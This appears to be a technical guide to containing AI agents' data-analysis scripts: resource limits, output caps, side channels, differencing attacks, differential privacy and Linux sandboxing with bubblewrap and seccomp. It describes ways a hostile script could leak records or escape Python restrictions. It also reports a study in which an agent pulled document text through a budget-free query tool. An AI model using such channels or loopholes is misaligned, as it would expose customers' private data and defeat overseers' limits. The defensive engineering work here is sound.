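The 90-second limit needs a timer in the runner, because a script could switch off its own timer. When Python's `subprocess.run` times out, it kills only the process it started, and that process's children keep running. Killing the *process group*, a set of related processes that can receive a signal together, stops most of these children. A child can still leave the process group with one system call, but it needs permission to leave its control group.

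```python
try:
    proc.wait(timeout=90)
    timed_out = False
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    timed_out = True
(group / "cgroup.kill").write_text("1")
```

The last line kills everything in the control group, including processes that start during the kill. It runs even when the script finishes on time, because a script can leave a background process behind. The code is meant for scripts whose output goes to a size-limited file. If the runner collected the output in its own memory, a script that printed endlessly could exhaust that memory, which the script's control group doesn't limit.

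The isolation layer determines what enforces the time limit. A WebAssembly runtime can itself interrupt a program, while an enclave's host controls when the enclave gets processor time.

### Disk space, file counts and compressed data

`RLIMIT_FSIZE` limits the size of each file but not the number of files, so a script can fill the disk with many smaller ones. It can also create millions of empty files, which take up little space but use up the file system's supply of file entries. An in-memory scratch directory can limit both:

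```sh
mount -t tmpfs -o size=1g,nr_inodes=10000,nosuid,nodev tmpfs /sandbox/scratch
```

The company can limit scratch space on disk with a file-system quota on space and file entries, or by giving each script a small, fixed-size disk image. Another control-group setting, `io.max`, limits how fast a group reads from or writes to a disk. It slows a script down, as `cpu.max` does.

Compressed files can become much larger when a script unpacks them. The common ZIP method can shrink repetitive data by about a thousand to one, so a customer could attach a 10 MB archive that expands to 10 GB. The size stated in the archive may be false, so a program that unpacks it should count the bytes as they come out and stop at a limit. If a script unpacks an archive inside the sandbox, the sandbox's memory and disk limits also contain the damage. Those limits don't apply if the trusted job that prepares the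 snapshot unpacks attachments on the host, so that job needs its own.

Parquet files can also expand in memory, even without an attacker. A column that repeats one product name two million times takes very little space on disk but may take far more memory once a library turns it into separate Python strings.

### The budgets in the support company's system

Suppose the snapshot is 40 GB and one core can read and decode 1 GB per second. A script that reads everything takes 40 seconds on one core, about 80 on half a core and about 160 on a quarter. With a 90-second time limit, a correct script would finish under the first two processor limits and fail under the third. Lowering the processor limit therefore has the same effect as shortening the time limit, so the company has to choose the two together. If the disk is the bottleneck, the processor limit matters less.

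Loading the whole table breaks the 4 GB memory limit. A script that reads only the columns it needs, in batches, can find repeat complaints with far less memory:

```python
from collections import Counter
import pyarrow.dataset as ds

pairs = Counter()
data = ds.dataset("/sandbox/data", format="parquet")
for batch in data.to_batches(columns=["customer", "product"]):
    pairs.update(zip(batch.column("customer").to_pylist(),
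                     batch.column("product").to_pylist()))

repeats = Counter(p for (c, p), n in pairs.items() if n > 1)
print(repeats.most_common(10))
```

The list of pairs has at most two million entries and takes up a few hundred megabytes. The script is also much faster than a full scan because it skips the complaint text, which makes up most of the 40 GB.

Batch size needs more care when a script reads the complaints themselves. The records average 20 KB each, so a batch of 100,000 takes about 2 GB, and a library may load several batches ahead. The agent can ask for smaller batches, and the trusted job can write the Parquet file in smaller row groups, the blocks of rows that many libraries load as a unit.

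### Choosing limits from measured runs

Memory needs are likely to be hard to guess because agents' scripts vary so much. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of programming tasks with two models. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB. In the most extreme task, memory averaged only 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB for a few seconds. Three runs of another task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the agent wrote a different solution each time. These were coding agents on a single machine, so the figures won't carry over to support records, but a company should expect similar variation.

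The support company can choose its limits in five steps:

1. Collect real questions from analysts and let the agent write scripts for them with very generous limits, on a snapshot of full size.
2. Run as many scripts at once as the company expects on a busy day.
3. For each script, record the wall-clock time, CPU time, peak memory and highest number of processes. Control groups keep a record of all of these except wall-clock time.
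4. Read the slowest and largest scripts to separate useful work from runaway loops and bad joins. Set the limits somewhat above the useful ones.
5. Run the same scripts under the new limits, count the kills and check that the answers haven't changed.

The second step matters because scripts slow each other down. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten agent operations ten times under each of three allocations of processor and memory. With smaller allocations, the operations took longer and run times varied more. The TideSand system holds an operation back until the machine has room for it, instead of starting it immediately with too few resources. A simple queue gives the support company much of the same benefit, provided the 90 seconds start when the script starts, not when it joins the queue.

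Recorded memory peaks can overstate how much memory a script needs when it reads large files. The kernel uses spare memory to cache file contents, so a script that needs 300 MB may appear to use everything its control group allows. The group's `memory.stat` file lists the script's own memory separately, but it shows only current use, so readings taken every few seconds can miss a short peak. Rerunning the script under progressively lower limits until it fails gives a more reliable estimate.

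Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows that raising resource limits reduced infrastructure failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. These failures affected 5.8 percent of tasks when the benchmark's recommended resources were a strict limit, 2.1 percent with three times those resources, and 0.5 percent with no limit.

Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources changed the success rate little, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under strict limits, partly because agents could use methods that needed more memory. Anthropic therefore recommends setting a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the system kills the task. The support company might reserve 1 GB per script and kill at 4 GB. A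 factor of three suited that benchmark, but the company should choose its own factor from the measurements.

### When limits are too low or too high

If a limit is too low, the system kills useful scripts. The agent then uses more of its 200 runs, and more tokens, to rewrite code that was already correct.

Partial answers are more dangerous because they look normal. After a timeout, an agent may write a script that reads only the first few files, or one that stops itself after 80 seconds and prints the count so far. If the final answer doesn't mention this, the analyst will assume it covers all the complaints. The runner should always return the script's status separately from its output. The company can also tell the agent to print the number of rows read and compare it with the known total, which would show, for example, that a script had read only 1,300,000 of 2,000,000 rows.

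High limits let one runaway script delay other people's work and give a hostile script more time and memory to attack the kernel. They may cost little; Anthropic, for example, charges $0.05 per hour for its hosted containers beyond a free monthly allowance. For other workloads, the sandbox is a large expense. In tests by Li and colleagues on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, processor and memory made up 16.4 percent of the total cost with the model GPT-6 Sol and 74.2 percent with GPT-6 Luna.

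Zheng and colleagues argue that a system should slow down or freeze an agent's work instead of killing it, because killing it can destroy everything the agent has worked out so far. Their argument applies when the agent runs in the same sandbox as its tools. In the support company's system, the agent runs elsewhere and each script starts fresh, so killing a script loses at most 90 seconds of work. The argument is stronger for a system that keeps one Python session open between scripts, since killing the session would erase all its variables.

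### Session budgets

Even with limits on each script, a session of 200 scripts can take five hours, or need 800 GB of memory if the agent starts them all at once. The company therefore also needs to limit how many scripts run simultaneously, perhaps to two, and their total run time. If most scripts finish in a few seconds, a total of one hour is plenty for a normal session, and a faulty agent would use it up after 40 scripts that each run to their time limit.

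Zheng and colleagues found that in 108 of 111 tasks with one model, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and the longest series had 56 repetitions. Programmers normally rerun a test after each change, so these runs weren't all wasted, but an agent that keeps retrying a failing query would look similar.

The runner has to keep count of the scripts, and it should count them per analyst per day as well as per session. Otherwise anyone can get a fresh budget by opening a new conversation. It shouldn't count scripts that fail because of a machine fault.

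An agent that runs out of budget should still be able to answer. *R^3-Bench* (2026), a test of how models use a shared budget, shows the agent how many actions it has used and how many remain. When none remain, the software blocks further problem-solving actions but still lets the agent submit its answers. The support company's runner can likewise reject the 201st script and prompt the agent to answer from the results it has.

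### Telling the agent about its limits

An agent that knows it has 90 seconds and 4 GB can read two columns in batches from the start, instead of using up runs to discover those limits through failure. Anthropic changed its code execution tool for this reason in May 2026. The new version runs code the same way, but its description now includes the 90-second limit on each Python step so that Claude knows about it.

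The agent can also check its budget as it works. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the used and remaining budget for each tool to every round of the conversation. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the instructions include the number of cores, the amount of memory and a default limit of 120 seconds per command. The agent can request a longer limit for a single command and look up how many minutes and model tokens remain for the whole task.

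Telling the agent its budget doesn't replace enforcing it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents predicted the resources they still needed and whether they warned when they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at predicting and warning, with a correlation of about 0.35, so the company can't assume that a more capable model will keep to its budget.

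When a script reaches a limit, the runner needs to tell the agent which one, so that the agent can reduce the work after a timeout or use smaller batches after running out of memory. The exit code isn't enough, because both kinds of kill end the script with the same signal. The runner can tell them apart by checking its own timer and the control group's event counters.

| What happened | How the runner knows | Message to the agent |
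|---|---|---|
| Time ran out | The runner's timer expired | Stopped after 90 seconds. Read fewer columns or files. |
| The script used too much memory | The group reached its limit and the kernel killed a process | Killed at 4 GB. Read the data in batches. |
| The whole machine ran out of memory | The kernel killed a process, but the group was below its limit | The machine was overloaded. Run the same script again. |
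| Too many processes or threads | The group's process counter recorded a refusal | The limit is 64. Use fewer workers. |
| No runs left | The runner's own count | Answer from the results you have and say what is missing. |
| The script has a bug | Non-zero exit code and no limit reached | The Python error message |

Zheng and colleagues built a similar mechanism that, after killing a command for using too much memory, adds a plain-language note with the peak use and a suggestion to do less at once. They tested the memory controls by replaying recorded runs, so their results don't show whether agents write better scripts after such a note. Still, the note is easy to add, and a vague failure message doesn't tell the agent what to fix. The runner should use fixed wording for its own messages, because errors and run times can also reveal something about the records, which undermines the limits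 on what a script can return.

### Limits of a hosted service

A company that uses a hosted service has to accept the provider's limits. Anthropic's containers have 5 GiB of disk space, so the 40 GB of support records wouldn't fit. The company would have to upload a smaller extract or run the scripts on its own machine.

Anthropic's tool also reports its two time limits differently, and a developer who handles only one will misread the other. A Python step that exceeds 90 seconds produces an ordinary result with a non-zero exit code and the message `detection_timeout`, while a whole tool call that takes too long returns the error `execution_time_exceeded`. A command that produces too much output returns `output_file_too_large`.

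A container's lifetime matters for sensitive data as well as for cost. Anthropic saves a container's state after about five minutes without activity and can restore it for up to 30 days after the container was created. The `expires_at` value in its responses gives an earlier time than the 30-day limit, so the company shouldn't use it to decide when its uploaded records are gone.

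## Limiting what a script can return

A script that stays within its time and memory budgets can still print any record it can read. The support company caps output at 4,000 characters, which saves space in the model's context window and limits disclosure. However, a cap low enough to save that space may still do little to prevent disclosure.

A full output comes to about 1,000 tokens, so 200 of them would use a fifth of a million-token window.

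The harm from a disclosure depends only loosely on its length. One word can reveal that a particular customer has cancer, and 4,000 characters can hold 250 account numbers. A developer who sets the cap by how much text a model can comfortably read will usually set it far too high to protect short, sensitive values.

### Collecting the output

A runner usually reads a script's output through a *pipe*, a kernel buffer that connects two processes and normally holds 64 KB on Linux. If the runner stops reading after 4,000 characters, the buffer fills up and the script waits at its next print until the 90-second timer kills it. The agent then sees a timeout and tries to speed up the script, when the only problem was that it printed too much. If the runner closes the pipe instead, the script normally crashes at its next print and loses the rest of its work.

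The runner should therefore keep reading to the end and throw away what it doesn't need:

```python
def read_capped(pipe, head=3000, tail=900):
    first, last, total = b"", b"", 0
    while chunk := pipe.read(65536):
        total += len(chunk)
        room = head - len(first)
        first += chunk[:room]
        last = (last + chunk[room:])[-tail:]
    return first, last, total
```

This function uses little memory no matter how much the script prints. It must run in its own thread so the timer can run at the same time. It keeps the beginning of the output, where a table has its column names, and the end, where Python prints the line that names an error. The remaining 100 bytes are for a notice such as "Output cut: 3,900 of 1,254,300 bytes shown." Without the notice, the agent may mistake the visible rows for the whole table and count only those.

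The cap has to cover everything the script can send back, including error messages, because a script can put 250 account numbers into an error message as easily as into a printed line. Error messages go through a separate pipe, so the runner must either empty both pipes or merge them. Charts are harder to limit, because a 1 MB image file can hold 250 times as much data as the text cap allows, and a picture can show a list of names. The company can have the script return the numbers and let the runner draw the chart, or it can show the chart to the analyst without sending it to the model.

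Research systems differ on whether to truncate output. The recursive method of Zhang and colleagues does so to make the model keep long strings in variables instead of filling its context window, and the instructions warn the model about the truncation. Truncation doesn't keep the text confidential, because the model can print the next slice in the next round.

In their later experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a version that returned output whole and couldn't call other models from code. Because the two versions differed in both ways, the comparison doesn't show how much shortening the output helped.

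### How much 200 outputs can carry

If the snapshot includes the account numbers, a session can reveal 50,000 of them, because 200 outputs of 4,000 characters make 800,000 characters and each number takes 16. Forty such sessions could reveal the account numbers for all 2,000,000 records.

A script can also pack the account numbers more tightly. If they consist only of digits, ordinary keyboard characters can hold almost twice as many in the same space, because each character has 95 possible values and a digit has ten. The runner should count bytes, not characters. If it counts characters, a script can use the whole Unicode character set, which has more than a million possible values. Each character can then stand for six digits, and a script can return 300,000 account numbers in one session.

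The same cap protects long texts better than short ones. Complaints average 20 KB, so a session can return only about 40 complete ones. But a script can search for the word "diagnosed" and print the 80 characters around each match, which allows 50 extracts per output and 10,000 per session.

A cap on the whole session helps more than a smaller cap on each script. Most useful results are short tables, so the company might allow 40,000 characters per session and still let a single script print 4,000 for an occasional long result. That would cut the possible loss from 50,000 account numbers to 2,500.

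Everything the runner returns also reaches the model provider. Agents commonly send the conversation so far with each new request, so if a script prints an account number, the agent may send it again with every later request. Deleting the number from the support company's transcript doesn't delete any copy the model provider has kept.

### Exit codes and run times

A script that prints nothing can still send information through a *side channel*, such as its timing, errors or resource use. If the runner reports only success or failure, the script can succeed or fail depending on what it finds in the data. This reveals one bit per run, or 200 bits in a session of 200 runs, which is enough for three 16-digit account numbers. If the runner also returns the exit code, a number from 0 to 255, each run can reveal eight bits.

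Run times can carry a similar amount of information. If the runner reports them to the second, a script can encode data by sleeping for a chosen time between 1 and 90 seconds. The 90 possible values give about 6.5 bits per run, or 1,300 bits per session, enough for 24 account numbers. Leaving the time out of the message doesn't solve this, because the software that called the runner can measure how long the reply took. The runner could return results only at fixed points, such as after 10, 30 or 90 seconds, which cuts the signal to 1.6 bits per run. Returning every result after exactly 90 seconds removes the signal, but running 200 scripts one after another then always takes five hours.

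These channels hardly matter when a script can return 4,000 characters of free text, but they become important when the company replaces free text with something stricter. Two hundred bits can answer 200 yes-or-no questions about named people, such as whether customer 88213 mentions cancer. The notice about cut output has the same weakness, because the script controls how much it prints and can encode a value in the reported length. A strict runner should say only that it cut the output, and it should give the same short message for every kind of failure. This makes bugs harder for the agent to fix, so developers should let it test scripts on invented records with full error messages.

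### A free tool that could return text

A limit can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave an agent read-only access to 26.5 million Slovak web documents to look for systematic defects. The agent had a budget of 300 document inspections per run. It saw 400 characters of each document in a random sample and up to 6,000 in a full inspection. Both used the budget, but SQL queries that counted or grouped documents did not.

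The free query tool didn't check what the query returned. An agent could take the first 120 characters of each document, group identical openings and ask for the count of each group. The result is formally a table of counts, but it includes the text of those openings.

Šuppa and colleagues reviewed every logged call to this tool. No query returned document text in the three runs that followed the study's protocol. In a fourth run outside the protocol, which used the more capable Claude Opus 5, three calls returned text, including common document openings and extracted e-mail addresses. Later versions of the tool reject such queries.

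The loophole did little harm because the documents were already public and the budget was there to control how much the agent read. In the support company's system, the same query would send complaint text to the model provider while the budget stood at zero. Four runs are too few to tell how often agents find such a gap. The runner should log everything it returns, since without a log nobody could have checked these runs.

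### Replacing identifiers with codes

Agents can often work without real names or numbers. Anthropic describes software that replaces e-mail addresses, phone numbers and names with codes before the model sees them. When the agent sends a code to an approved tool, the software replaces it with the real value. This lets an agent copy contacts from a spreadsheet into a customer database without the model reading the addresses.

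The support company can do the same for its analysts. If one asks for the ten customers who wrote in most often, the model receives ten codes, which the software replaces with names on the analyst's screen. The software should restore names only on that screen. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent put codes somewhere an outsider can read, and the software would turn them into names there too.

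Replacing account numbers with codes is much safer in the snapshot than in the output. An output filter has to recognise an account number, and a script can evade it by printing the number backwards or with a letter between the digits. If the trusted job puts the codes into the snapshot, the script never has the real numbers to disguise. The complaint text still needs separate cleaning.

Codes also leave the rest of the record in place. A customer who bought an unusual product in a small town on a known date may be easy to recognise from those facts alone. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents can reconstruct identities by combining information from elsewhere with details that identify nobody on their own. Safeguards reduced this risk but could also make the agents worse at legitimate tasks. Codes therefore protect well against accidental disclosure, but much less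 well against someone trying to find a particular person.

### Fixed output formats

The runner can reject all free text. For example, it might accept at most 20 rows, each with a product from a known list and a whole number up to 2,000,000, and sort the rows itself. Complaint text then can't pass, and neither can an instruction a customer has planted in it.

A hostile script can still encode sensitive data in the numbers it returns. Each returned value holds about 21 bits, so 20 values can encode about eight account numbers. Over 200 scripts, that is roughly 1,600 account numbers, compared with 50,000 for free text. The runner can check that a value is a whole number in the right range, but it can't verify that arbitrary Python code produced the value by counting.

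Any stronger promise requires trusted code to do the counting. The agent can submit a query in a restricted form of SQL for a trusted program to check and run. The company could also run the agent's script separately on each customer's complaints, using a fresh sandbox each time, let it return only a category, and count the categories in trusted code. This second method keeps some of the freedom of Python but could require starting hundreds of thousands of sandboxes for one question.

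### Minimum group sizes and differencing

Once trusted code does the counting, it can withhold small groups. *DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a database tool that releases a group only if at least *k* different people contribute to it. The tool counts people rather than rows, because one customer who files the same complaint a hundred times would otherwise pass as a group of a hundred. It also allows only certain calculations in the final result, such as counts, sums and averages. Allowing every SQL function that summarises rows could reveal individual entries, since the maximum of a text column is one of its entries.

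Two large groups can still reveal one person. Suppose *k* is 10 and the agent asks two questions:

- How many customers mention a cancer diagnosis? The answer is 1,204.
- How many customers other than 88213 mention a cancer diagnosis? The answer is 1,203.

Both groups are far above the minimum, but the difference shows that customer 88213 mentioned a cancer diagnosis. This *differencing attack* works just as well with amounts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, only one taxpayer lives in the North, so an attacker can work out that person's tax by asking for the total paid in all regions and then for the total without the North.

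Wang and colleagues tested such combinations on data-analysis agents. When the attacker chose the queries step by step, between 8 and 44 percent of the prepared attacks worked on four open-source systems. When the attacker gave only a general goal and let the agent plan the queries, 20 to 40 percent worked. Google's BigQuery agent failed in 12 percent of the tests of each kind. The Databricks agent resisted all the step-by-step attacks and failed in 4 percent (one case in 25) of the tests where it planned the queries itself.

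Changing the model made the step-by-step attacks less successful but didn't stop them. Against one open-source system, 44 percent succeeded with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16 percent with Sonnet 4.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system must track what it has released over the whole session, because each query looks harmless on its own.

Tracking earlier questions is difficult. If the runner refuses any question whose group differs from an earlier question's group by fewer than ten people, an attacker can still combine three or more answers, because the runner compares only pairs. He also learns from a refusal that the difference is small.

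### Checking by people

*Trusted research environments* are secure computer systems in which approved researchers analyse sensitive records, such as hospital data, without taking copies away. Before a table leaves the system, trained staff typically check it for small groups, for revealing extreme values and for overlaps with earlier releases. Unlike an automatic rule, they can also ask why the researcher needs the table.

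Having staff review every result doesn't suit an agent that reads 200 results in a session, because staff would take hours or days and the agent needs the results in seconds. Reviewing only the final answer is realistic, but it protects the records only if the model runs inside the secure environment. Otherwise, the intermediate results have already reached the model provider by the time of the review. The company would therefore have to host a model on its own machines and have a person check the one answer that leaves.

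### Rebuilding records from counts

Differencing is the simplest case of a more general attack. Suppose there are three customers, A, B and C, and the system only reports how many customers in a pair mention an illness. The count is one for A and B, two for B and C, and one for A and C. These counts add up to four, and each customer is counted twice, so two customers mention an illness in total, and they must be B and C.

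Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003) that the attack still works when the answers are quite inaccurate. They considered a database with one yes-or-no value for each of *n* people and an attacker who asks for counts over random groups. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, the attacker needs somewhat more than *n* counts to work out nearly all the values. He does this in a reasonable computing time by finding a set of values that approximately fits all the answers.

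For two million people, the square root is about 1,400, and the attacker would need millions of counts. The limit of 200 scripts makes that impractical if each returns only a few numbers. But an attacker who targets 50 particular customers needs far fewer counts, and rounding every answer to the nearest five probably wouldn't stop him. He can get around a minimum group size by adding the same 10,000 other customers to every count.

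### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect the answers. A system achieves it by adding random noise of a carefully chosen size. Let *D* and *D′* be two versions of the data that differ only in one customer's records, and let *M* be the program that produces the noisy answer. The program is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

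Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which the basic version sets to zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a customer's records as without them. Someone who first thought there was a 50 percent chance that the customer was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 73 percent after seeing the result.

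The *Laplace mechanism* is the standard way to release a count under this rule:

1. Find the *sensitivity*, the most that one customer can change the answer. For a count of customers it is 1.
2. Divide the sensitivity by ε to get the noise scale *b*.
3. Draw a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and becomes less likely by a factor of e for every *b* you move away from it.
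4. Add that number to the true count and release the sum.

One more customer shifts the distribution by 1, which changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*). Since *b* is 1/ε, that factor is e^ε, as the definition requires.

The ε spent on each question adds up. If the support company allows a total ε of 1 for 200 counts, split evenly, each count gets 0.005. The noise scale is then 1/0.005, or 200, which gives a standard deviation of 200√2, about 283. In the differencing attack, the noise in the difference between the two answers would have a standard deviation of 400, enough to hide the single customer.

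### Which questions survive the noise

| Question | True answer | With this noise |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two faults affects more customers? | 41,000 and 37,500 | The order is practically certain to be right |
| What share of customers write in twice? | 180,000 of 1,100,000 | Still 16 percent |
| Did more customers complain this month than last? | 10,100, up from 9,800 | Wrong direction about one time in five |
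| How many customers did a battery burn? | 12 | Useless, and possibly a negative number |

This rule leaves large totals and clear differences visible but hides rare events. That is a serious problem for a company that has to notice twelve burns, so it needs another way to answer safety questions, such as a fixed report that trusted staff have reviewed. The rule also prevents scripts from returning sample rows or quotations from complaints. An agent that normally starts by printing a few rows can instead look at invented rows with the same columns.

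Asking fewer questions reduces the noise most. With ten counts instead of 200, each gets an ε of 0.1 and the standard deviation falls to 14. A table of counts by product uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count if trusted code puts each customer in only one row. The runner can also store its noisy answers and repeat them without using more of the budget. If it drew new noise each time without deducting from the budget, an agent could ask the same question many times and average out the noise.

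Counting complaints instead of customers requires more noise, because one customer may have filed a hundred complaints. Trusted code has to limit how many complaints it counts per customer, and a limit of three requires three times as much noise as counting customers.

Calculating the combined privacy loss more precisely than by simple addition also helps. Matsumoto and colleagues do this with noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). For the support company's 200 counts, with a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in ten million, a standard method of this kind reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 283 to about 80. The guarantee is slightly weaker because δ is no longer zero.

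### Private query tools for agents

The tool by Matsumoto and colleagues combines noise with a minimum group size. Noise can make a group of three appear to have 15 members, so the tool checks both the true count and the noisy one against the minimum. In tests on a standard business database, it answered more queries within a fixed budget than an older tool, SmartNoise SQL, but was slightly less accurate on simple single queries. The tests used a minimum group size of one, so they don't show how much useful detail a larger minimum would remove.

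The tool loses its record of spent budget when it restarts, so the program around it has to keep that record. The support company should keep one record across all sessions and analysts, because two analysts can compare their answers. A new snapshot shouldn't reset the budget, because it contains mostly the same customers. The tool also doesn't protect against timing attacks, so the runner has to control when it replies.

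*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) applies differential privacy to questions about text. The system turns documents into database tables, then has a language model translate each question into SQL. Two correct translations of the same question can need very different amounts of noise. For example, a query that counts the patients who got a certain drug from a cardiologist can link doctors directly to prescriptions, where one doctor may have hundreds, or go through hospital visits, each with only a few medication orders. The system looks for the translation that needs the least noise, and found it in 75.3 percent of test cases. This search must also be private, because the best choice depends on the data and could reveal something about it.

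Sadia and colleagues also translate written rules about who may learn what into database views. They report no leaks when the translation is correct, but the best models scored 89 percent on a measure of translation accuracy, so a person needs to inspect the views before anyone uses them.

The first step, turning two million complaints into a table, is the difficult one for the support company. A model has to read every complaint, so the company would have to run that model on its own machines to keep the text from the provider. If the model misread a complaint, the mistake would remain in the table, and the added noise would make it harder to notice.

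## Process sandboxes, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Read-only files, budgets and output caps work only if a script can't tamper with the runner or take over the kernel. The support company can restrict an ordinary process, put a substitute kernel between the script and the real one, or give the script a small virtual machine with its own kernel. These options differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a hostile script can reach.

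### Removing functions from Python

The method with the least overhead is to run the script inside the runner's own Python process, after removing built-in functions that could do harm. In *EFFGEN*, Srivastaya, Hussain and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source agent framework with such a tool. The tool removes seven functions, including `open` and `eval`, and allows imports of only twelve modules, such as `math` and `json`. They acknowledge that "several attack vectors remain" and recommend running the tool in a Docker container, so that the operating system isolates the script.

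Removing functions fails because Python's objects are linked to each other. Every value leads to its class, and every class leads to related ones. This harmless line starts from an empty pair of brackets and lists hundreds of classes in the running process:

```python
().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()
```

Some of those classes may lead back to files or modules that the tool was supposed to hide. The script also shares memory with the runner, so it may find passwords there or switch off the timer. The libraries that data scripts need are a further problem. For example, pyarrow opens Parquet files with its own compiled code, so a script that can import it can read files without Python's `open`.

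Checking the code before running it helps a little. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a biology tool in which a language model writes functions to analyse genetic sequences. The model sees rows of the user's data, so a malicious input file could lead it to write hostile code. The tool therefore rejects forbidden functions and any attribute name that begins with a double underscore, which would block the line above. It then compiles exactly the code it inspected. *SeqMaestro* acknowledges that these checks stop only accidental or casual misuse, and that stopping a patient adversary requires process isolation, which the tool doesn't have.

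A filter is more useful when the code that passes it still runs inside a real boundary. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that runs machine-learning experiments, checks code for banned functions and modules, then runs it in a Docker container with common datasets mounted read-only. The support company could use such a filter to return obvious mistakes to the agent without using up one of its 200 runs.

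A language much smaller than Python can be safe without a sandbox. The calculator in EffGen accepts only arithmetic and a fixed list of mathematical functions, so an expression cannot name a file. The calculator still needs a time limit, since `9**9**9` has about 370 million digits.

### Building a process sandbox in order

On Linux, the runner creates a process and restricts what it can do before the script starts. The order of these restrictions matters because applying some of them requires permissions that later ones remove.

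| Step | What the script loses |
|---|---|
| 1. Switch to an unprivileged account | Administrator rights and access to the runner's files |
| 2. Create new namespaces | Its view of other processes, the network and shared memory |
| 3. Build a restricted file tree | All files except Python, the snapshot, the script and scratch space |
| 4. Drop capabilities | Any remaining administrator powers, such as mounting disks |
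| 5. Set the no-new-privileges flag | The chance to gain power by starting a privileged program |
| 6. Apply Landlock rules | Access to directories that step 3 exposed by mistake |
| 7. Install a seccomp filter | System calls that Python doesn't need |
| 8. Start Python | Nothing more, but Python and its children inherit all the limits |

Each script should run under an account that owns no files and is separate from the runner's. If a script escapes its file tree, ordinary file permissions still limit it. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which tests model-written solutions to programming problems, switches from the administrator's account to a fixed unprivileged one just before it runs each program.

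Each kind of *namespace* hides a different part of the machine. In a new process namespace, the script sees only itself and its children. In a new network namespace, it has only a loopback device, which connects a machine to itself, so it can't contact other machines. A user namespace has its own list of accounts, so a process can be the administrator inside it but have only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the machine. This lets a user without administrator rights build a sandbox.

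User namespaces also carry a security risk. A process that is administrator in its own namespace can use parts of the kernel that ordinary users otherwise can't reach, and a flaw there could compromise the whole machine. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces for this reason, so sandboxing software may need an explicit exception. The sandbox should prevent the script from creating more user namespaces.

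*Capabilities* divide the administrator's power into about 40 parts. For example, one lets a process load code into the kernel, and another lets it change network settings. The runner has to drop its capabilities after it builds the file tree, because mounting directories requires one of them.

The *no-new-privileges* flag stops a process and all its children from gaining privileges by starting a program marked to run with the file owner's rights. A process can't clear the flag once it is set. An unprivileged process must set it before the kernel accepts a seccomp filter or Landlock rules.

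*Landlock* is a kernel feature that lets any process, even an unprivileged one, restrict its own access to files and the network (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The runner lists the directories that the script may read or write. These rules partly repeat the restricted file tree, but they can still block access if someone later adds a directory to the tree by mistake.

*Seccomp* checks each system call against a small filter program. The filter can read the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. It can't check a file name, because the call contains only the name's address in the process's memory. The runner therefore uses seccomp to block kinds of calls and Landlock to block access to particular files. It installs the seccomp filter last because the earlier setup steps use calls, such as mount, that the script shouldn't be able to make.

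A seccomp filter for Python can't be very strict. *Klear-CodeTest* allows 78 system calls for C and C++ programs but 312 for Python, out of somewhat more than 350 in Linux. Even a short list of blocked calls is useful if it includes those that mount file systems, load kernel code or inspect other processes. The filter should also block io_uring, an interface that lets a program queue file and network operations without a separate system call for each.

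### A bubblewrap command for the support company

Bubblewrap is a small open-source program that performs most of these steps. It starts with an empty file tree in memory and adds only what the command line specifies, according to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*.

```sh
bwrap \
  --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
  --new-session --die-with-parent --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /srv/runtime/usr /usr \
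  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --ro-bind /srv/snapshots/2026-10-07 /sandbox/data \
  --ro-bind /srv/jobs/17/script.py /sandbox/script.py \
  --bind /srv/jobs/17/scratch /sandbox/scratch \
  --remount-ro / --chdir /sandbox/scratch \
  --cap-drop ALL --seccomp 10 \
  /usr/bin/python3 -I /sandbox/script.py 10< /srv/policy/python.bpf
```

The runner starts this command from the unprivileged account, inside the script's control group and with its own timer running. `/srv/runtime/usr` contains Python and its data libraries.

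The first line of options creates the namespaces and prevents the script from making further user namespaces. By default, bubblewrap creates only a new mount namespace, so a command without `--unshare-all` or `--unshare-net` gives the script access to the host's network. The `--new-session` option cuts the script off from the runner's terminal. Without it, a script might be able to send commands to that terminal, where they would run outside the sandbox. The `-I` option makes Python ignore environment variables and any packages in the user's directory.

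Bubblewrap sets the no-new-privileges flag itself, and `--seccomp 10` loads a filter that the company compiled beforehand. The command sets no Landlock rules. A small launcher inside the sandbox can apply them before it starts Python, but the seccomp filter is already active by then, so it must allow Landlock's three system calls.

Bubblewrap has no safe default policy. According to the documentation that Debian distributes with it, the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap". Two research projects show how much those arguments can differ.

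*CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes running millions of code files in bubblewrap with the whole host file system readable. Temporary in-memory directories cover the places a program might write to, so no change survives. This protects the host's files from damage, but the support company couldn't use the same setup, because a script might find the original records elsewhere on the disk and print them.

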